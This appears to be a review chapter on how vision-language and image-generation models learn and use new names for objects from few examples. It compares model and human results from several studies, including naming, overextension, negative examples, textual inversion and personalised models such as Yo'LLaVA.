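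Jiang and colleagues compared several models with 217 people. The strongest model given the pictures was a 1.1-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, which, like Frozen, connects a picture network to a language model. GPT-3.5 and BERT were given written descriptions of the scenes instead. Flamingo and BERT were trained on the training problems, but GPT-3.5 was not. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the tasks and the average over all nine. Random guessing would average 20%.

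| Task | Flamingo, pictures | BERT, descriptions | GPT-3.5, descriptions | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 49.3 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 92.4 |
| Whole object | 19.2 | 19.5 | 98.2 | 79.1 |
| Position | 18.8 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 48.7 |
| Number | 84.2 | 21.8 | 22.7 | 93.9 |
| Pointing hand | 18.0 | 99.8 | 26.7 | 54.8 |
| Average of all nine | 41.0 | 68.3 | 63.1 | 73.7 |

The whole-object task is the closest to Quine's problem. Each scene contains three objects and comes with three words, so a learner has to compare several scenes to work out which word belongs to which object. Flamingo did no better than guessing. GPT-3.5 beat the human participants, but the descriptions it was given had already divided each scene into objects and named their properties in English. Jiang and colleagues compare this to translation. GPT-3.5 could match words to referents across scenes when the descriptions had already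 identified the possible referents.

In the pointing task, a hand points to one of three objects, and the invented word names the property that sets that object apart. If the hand points to a cube beside two cylinders, the word probably means "cube", even if the cube is also blue. People found this hard, and Flamingo scored at chance. BERT scored almost perfectly, but only after practice with descriptions that stated which object the hand pointed to, so its score is weak evidence about learning from a gesture.

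The models in this 2023 comparison were small or worked only with text. Models such as GPT-4.1 take pictures directly and name a single new object almost without error, but each picture in their naming task shows one labelled category, which leaves little doubt about what the name refers to. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) compares newer vision-language models with people on names for unfamiliar things.

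## Naming a new object from one picture: current vision-language models

The naming tests for Frozen and its successors used photographs of familiar things, so each new name competed with the object's ordinary name. *Would you still call this Dax?* also includes objects that have no existing name, and compares how broadly models and people apply a new name to other objects.

The researchers made 90 concepts. Thirty are familiar things, such as a chair named "blomwich". Thirty combine familiar things, such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and thirty are invented objects that an image generator drew from written specifications. The researchers then altered each picture in 11 ways, in up to 20 steps, each building on the last. For example, a golden retriever loses one body part after another. This produced 19,176 images. The researchers checked 100 alterations by hand and found that 18 had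 gone wrong.

The tests covered three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2-VL, Idefics3 and Molmo2), plus GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None is a leading model today.

### Writing a name and accepting it

The study has three measures:

1. **Writing the name.** The model sees the original picture captioned with its new name, four similar-looking pictures with one-word captions, and finally an altered version of the original. It has to complete the caption "This image is best described by the reference:".
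2. **The probability of the name.** The prompt is the same, but the researchers calculate how probable the new name is in the gap. They could do this only for the open models.
3. **Rating.** The model sees only the original and the altered picture, reads the new name, and rates whether both could be called by it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

The first two tasks test whether the model can produce the new name. It can copy the name from the prompt, but it has to choose it over the other captions and any ordinary word. Rating tests whether the model can understand the name, because the question supplies it.

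Every new name consists of three tokens, and the second measure averages their log probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{3} \sum_{i=1}^{3} \ln p(t_i \mid t_{<i}, C)$$

Here $t_i$ is the *i*-th token of the name and *C* is the prompt. This average can make a name look easier to produce than it is. If the first token has a probability of 0.1 and the other two have 0.9 each, the average corresponds to 0.43 per token, but the model would write the whole name only 8% of the time. Induction heads make the later tokens easy to predict once the model has produced the first, so the first token is the hardest part.

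All five models wrote the new name least often for familiar objects and most often for invented ones, with the combinations in between. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the new names most, and GPT-4o mini particularly favoured ordinary words. The probabilities showed largely the same pattern. Qwen2-VL used the new names 6–10% more when the other pictures in the prompt were random or similar only in colour.

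The next table shows how well each model's ratings agreed with people's ratings and with the model's own naming. Both columns are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Its ratings and people's ratings | Its ratings and its own naming |
|---|---|---|
| Idefics3 8B | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.86 |
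| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.29 |

GPT-4o mini's ratings of where a name applies agreed best with people's, but they were the least predictive of when the model would write the name itself, a mismatch that a study using only ratings would have missed.

### When an object already has a name

The models tend not to use new names for familiar objects. The researchers compare this to mutual exclusivity, children's tendency to assume that a thing has only one name. A child who sees a banana and an unfamiliar fruit and hears "Show me the dax" usually picks the unfamiliar fruit. *Visually Grounded Speech Models for Low-resource Languages and Cognitive Modelling* (2024) uses the word "paw" to explain that when every object in view already has a name, the child may take the new word to mean a part or feature.

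*Deep daxes* (2020) describes this choice as Bayesian inference. If both objects are equally likely to be meant, then

$$p(\text{unfamiliar} \mid \text{dax}) = \frac{p(\text{dax} \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(\text{dax} \mid \text{unfamiliar}) + p(\text{dax} \mid \text{familiar})}$$

Suppose a speaker would use a word the child doesn't know for the unfamiliar fruit half the time, but for a banana only 2% of the time. The unfamiliar fruit then has a 96% chance of being the right choice. In a home with two languages, the banana may have a second name the child hasn't learned yet. If that raises the 2% to 25%, the chance falls to 67%. This would explain why the bias is weaker in bilingual and trilingual children, a finding that *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias* (2024) mentions.

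But this inference cannot explain why a model doesn't write "blomwich", because the caption already identifies the object the word names. Competition between logits is a simpler explanation. If "chair" has a logit of 8, the first token of "blomwich" has a logit of 6, and everything else is negligible, the new name gets 12% of the probability. If the object is invented and its best ordinary description has a logit of only 4, the new name gets 88% with the same logit of 6.

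Evidence on how models understand new words fits this explanation. In *MEBench*, Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models questions such as "Where is the dax?" and found only a weak tendency to choose the unfamiliar object. So models can prefer a known name when they write, even if they don't assume, as children do, that a new word refers to an unfamiliar object. In the ratings, models accepted new names for familiar objects about as readily as for invented objects, so the known name interfered only when they had to produce the new one.

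Whether answering "chair" instead of the new name is an error depends on what the user wants. The unfinished caption calls for the best description of the picture, and "chair" is an accurate one. A common word would be an error if someone had taught the model the name of a product or pet and expected to hear it back. Asking the model "What did I call this?" would distinguish a model that has not learned the name from one that has chosen the more common word.

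### Names that spread too far

Overextension is using a word for things it does not cover, as small children do when they call every four-legged animal a dog. To measure it in models, the researchers had 30 people rate 800 pairs of pictures, with three ratings per pair.

People and models broadly agreed on which changes matter. Adding or removing parts lowered the ratings most, followed by deforming the shape. Changing the colour or size barely affected most models' ratings, which stayed close to 7, although Molmo2's fell below 5 for colour. But the models were much more lenient than people. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. The correlations in the table do not measure this difference, because a model that rated every pair two points too high would still put them in the same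 order.

People were also stricter about invented objects than familiar ones, rating them two points lower by the last step, whereas the models' ratings hardly differed. People know that a dog without a tail is still a dog, but they don't know which parts an invented object can lose and still be the same kind of object. The models seem to rely mostly on how similar the pictures look.

Some of the leniency may come from a tendency to agree. When the researchers gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of completely different objects, it most often answered 3, but in 30% of cases it answered 6, meaning that both could have the same name. The human participants all passed attention checks that used a few unrelated pairs. The researchers ran the 1,000-pair test on only one model.

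Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, found the same priority for shape when models chose between two new names. They showed versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked about a yellow cube. The models tended to choose the name that matched its shape, and more so with photographs than with written descriptions. In the descriptions, whichever property came first had more influence. When the researchers taught a single name through text alone, Claude and GPT did not extend it to objects that matched only in shape or only in colour. The format of the examples can therefore reverse these models' tendency to overextend names.

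### Ruling out meanings with negative examples

A single picture of a blomwich cannot show which other objects count as blomwiches. Pictures of things that are not blomwiches can help, and *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) measured how well models use such negative examples. A model sees one positive example and a few negative ones, then labels a new picture as positive or negative. The task does not involve a name, so it tests only whether the model has found the right concept.

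The main test uses generated animals that combine one of eight shapes, five textures and five patterns. If *V*(*I*) is the set of properties in picture *I*, the possible concepts are

$$\mathcal{H} = \{\, h \subseteq V(I^{+}) : h \neq \emptyset,\ h \nsubseteq V(I^{-}_{j}) \text{ for every } j \,\}$$

A concept is any combination of properties that the positive example has and no negative example has in full. For example, a horse with sheep's wool and tiger stripes has three properties, which form seven possible combinations. A woolly, striped cat as a negative example rules out wool, stripes, and wool with stripes, leaving the four combinations that include "horse". Adding the constraint that exactly one property matters leaves only "horse".

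The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative pictures, so guessing scores 50%. In the first column, the models got only the labelled pictures. In the other columns, the researchers also told them that exactly one of shape, texture and pattern mattered. A "decisive" negative differs from the positive example only in the relevant property, so it rules out the other two. A "partial" negative rules out only one, so the model has to combine several.

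| Model | No hint | With hint | Decisive negatives | Partial negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74.8 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 71.4 | 88.6 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.5 | 67.1 | 71.1 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 55.1 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 62.8 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 58.4 | 61.7 | 62.9 | 60.1 |

Ogata and colleagues take the gain from the hint as a sign that models struggle to work out which properties to consider. This is only partly fair, because without the hint the concept in the example could also be "woolly horse", and "negative" would then be the correct answer for a scaly, spotted horse. They acknowledge this ambiguity and tested the two halves of the hint separately on open models. Naming the three properties helped Gemma 4 31B even when combinations were allowed, but saying that only one property mattered did not help. They did not run this check on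 the two proprietary models.

The open models failed for different reasons. InternVL3.5 38B scored 95.9% with correct written descriptions of the pictures but 68.1% with its own, so it mostly misread the pictures. Gemma 4 31B scored only 84.9% even with correct descriptions. It scored 95.4% when those described decisive negatives and 71.7% when they described partial ones, so it also had trouble combining evidence. Splitting the task into separate requests for proposing concepts, eliminating them and applying the one left raised Qwen3-VL 32B's score from 55.1% without the hint to 69.3%.

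A second test used photographs of 297 species that biologists have described since 2025. With three negative examples from the same phylum, such as other molluscs for a new snail, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 97.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 92.6%. When the negatives came from the same genus, the scores fell to 75.7% and 76.2%. More negative examples generally helped, especially when the species were closely related. Current models can therefore narrow down a concept quite well from a few pictures, but they still confuse things that look very similar.

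### A word that an image generator reads

With the methods described so far, the model loses the new concept when the prompt ends. To make a visual concept last, engineers can store it in trained vectors, as in the 2017 experiment. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) did this for a model that generates pictures from text in *An Image is Worth One Word*. Their method, textual inversion, learns one input embedding from three to five pictures of a concept, such as a particular teapot, and keeps the rest of the model frozen.

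The generator is a diffusion model. In training, software adds random noise to a compressed version of a picture, and the model learns to predict the noise so that it can remove it. It also reads a text prompt, which tells it what the picture shows. Textual inversion uses prompts such as "A photo of S\*", where S\* is the new word, and adjusts only that word's vector *v*:

$$v_{*} = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

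Here ε is the added noise, $z_t$ is the noisy picture at noise level *t*, $c_\theta(y)$ is the encoded prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction. The error falls only if the vector contains information about the teapot that helps the generator separate the teapot from the noise. Training starts from the vector of an ordinary word for the object and takes 5,000 steps, or about two hours.

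The generated pictures were about as similar to the originals as the originals were to one another. However, the similarity measure is not very sensitive to exact shape, and Gal and colleagues say precise shapes remained difficult. The word also worked in new sentences. For example, the generator could put food into a learned bowl, although it was trained only to reproduce the bowl. This ability may have come largely from the starting word.

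Using two or three vectors per concept did not make the pictures clearly more faithful, and it made them harder to change through the prompt. A higher learning rate moved the vector further from those of ordinary words, which captured more detail but reduced the influence of the rest of the prompt. Human-written descriptions of up to 30 words did worse than the trained vector, both in faithfulness and in how easily the prompt could change the picture. Two learned words could appear in one prompt, but the generator failed when asked to place the two things side by side.

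The model can use the word S\* only as input, like the input-only text tokens of Token Distillation. The generator outputs only pictures, so it cannot produce the word "S\*" when given a picture of the teapot.

### Choosing a name from a list

Trained name vectors can also work in the other direction, from picture to name. Adineera and Kim (2026), in *Seeing Before Naming*, did this with a CLIP-style model, which has one network for pictures and another for text and gives matching pairs similar vectors. For a picture *x* and a list of possible names, the probability of name *y* is

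$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(v(x) \cdot t(y) / \tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(v(x) \cdot t(j) / \tau\big)}$$

where *v*(*x*) is the picture's vector, *t*(*y*) is the name's vector and τ controls how strongly the model favours the best match. This is the softmax formula of a language model, with the picture in place of the internal state *h* and the encoded name in place of the output embedding.

SynerNet trains the tokens of each name on a few labelled pictures. It places the name in descriptions borrowed from other examples so that the name's vector does not depend on one phrasing. It also adjusts the encoded name using information from the pictures. With 16 pictures per category, SynerNet averaged 74.35% on four collections, against 72.45% for an earlier method that also learns names. With one picture per category, it averaged 55.5%, against 53.2%. It scored higher in all 20 combinations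 of collection and number of pictures, but the gain was small compared with the differences between collections. With 16 pictures per category, it scored 96.7% on landmarks and 45.4% on insects and spiders.

Adineera and Kim note that "novel" here means only new to the task, since they did not check whether the original model had already learned these categories. SynerNet only picks the best match from a fixed list of names and cannot use those names in a sentence.

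### Yo'LLaVA: a name the model can say

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Yo'LLaVA*, wanted a model that could both answer questions about a user's dog and call the dog by name. They started from LLaVA, an open vision-language model with 13 billion parameters, and about five pictures of each subject. Their method has an input side and an output side:

1. **Reading the name.** The name becomes a new token with its own input embedding. The researchers also train 16 further input vectors that stand for no word. The prompt then says "[name] is", followed by the 16 vectors, which work like a definition too detailed to put into words.
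2. **Saying the name.** The researchers add one vector for the name to LLaVA's output table and train it as well.

The remaining parameters stay frozen, so each subject adds only 18 trained vectors. The model is trained on questions and answers, such as "Can you see if [name] is in this photo?" with "Yes, [name] is in the photo". Because the answers contain the name, predicting them trains the name's output embedding. The researchers left the picture out of questions about the subject's appearance, because the model could otherwise have taken the answer from the picture without storing anything.

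If trained only on pictures of the subject, the model could learn to answer "yes" every time. The researchers therefore added about 100 random pictures and about 100 that looked similar to the subject, such as other yellow plush toys. Adding the similar pictures raised recognition accuracy from 75% to 91%. They serve the same purpose as the negative examples in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, but their effect lasts after the prompt ends.

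In the main test of 40 subjects, Yo'LLaVA answered correctly for 94.9% of pictures with the subject and 89.8% of pictures without it. The average, 92.4%, was about the same as GPT-4V's 92.5% with five pictures in its prompt, which took up about 5,000 tokens. However, Yo'LLaVA also overextended the names, which the average doesn't show because pictures without the subject were 40 times as common in this test. These rates imply about 316 correct "yes" answers and 1,360 false ones, so Yo'LLaVA was right only 19% of the times it reported seeing the subject.

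Most of the meaning is in the 16 extra vectors. When the researchers trained only the name's two vectors, the model recognised the subject just 24% of the time. The name therefore works somewhat like Minnow's placeholder, which stands for whatever the surrounding prompt describes.

To test whether the model could say the name, the researchers had it write captions for pictures of 29 objects and counted how many captions contained the right name. All of them did, compared with 96% for MyVLM, a rival system that relies on a separate recogniser. But the learned description already contained the name. The score also did not penalise captions that used the name for the wrong object, so a model that put it in every caption would also have scored 100%.

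### Several names to choose from

The result was much worse when a model had several learned names available. *Gate-and-Merge* (Ding and Yao, 2026) compared systems on 118 people, characters and objects, and tested recognition and naming separately. The paper's own system gives each concept a new token, with an input and an output embedding, and a small LoRA correction to the model's weights. When a picture or question seems to involve a concept, software switches on that concept's correction, and if there are several corrections, it merges them. RAP, another system in the comparison, does no training for a new concept. It retrieves a stored picture and description and adds them to the prompt.

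Recognition in the table is the average of two accuracies, one on pictures with the concept and one on pictures without it, so guessing scores 50%. The other columns show how often a caption contained the right name.

| System | Recognition, one concept | Name in caption, one concept | Name in caption, several concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 90.5 | 60.0 | 20.3 |
| Gate-and-Merge | 73.9 | 55.2 | 12.8 |
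| Yo'LLaVA | 58.2 | 47.5 | 7.6 |

Yo'LLaVA's 47.5% is far below the 100% in its original test. The comparison is not exact, because the pictures were different and Ding and Yao had to adapt the system to hold several names. But choosing the right name is plainly harder than repeating the only one available. RAP's lead is also less impressive than it looks, because 77.4% of its captions that contained the name copied the stored description word for word instead of describing the picture.

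One of Ding and Yao's checks shows why results differ between recognition and captioning. Their software switches a concept on if the question mentions its name or if the picture looks similar enough. When they made the similarity requirement stricter, recognition of several concepts did not change, but the share of captions with the right name fell from 12.8% to 8.2%. A recognition question contains the name, which is enough to switch the concept on, but a caption request does not, so the model has to get from the picture to the name unaided. *Ego* (2026) draws the same distinction between its recognition and captioning tests.

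Newer models still have this difficulty. *Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that both open and proprietary models had limited success at writing captions that draw on what the user had told them earlier. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best among the proprietary models, and RAP did worse than a model with no special training. One promising approach is to compare the candidates with each other. *ReCoG* (2026) asks the model how similar-looking products differ and stores the answers, since a description of a single object often leaves out the detail that sets it apart. This required no training and, of the methods compared, gave the best results in recognition, captioning and question answering.
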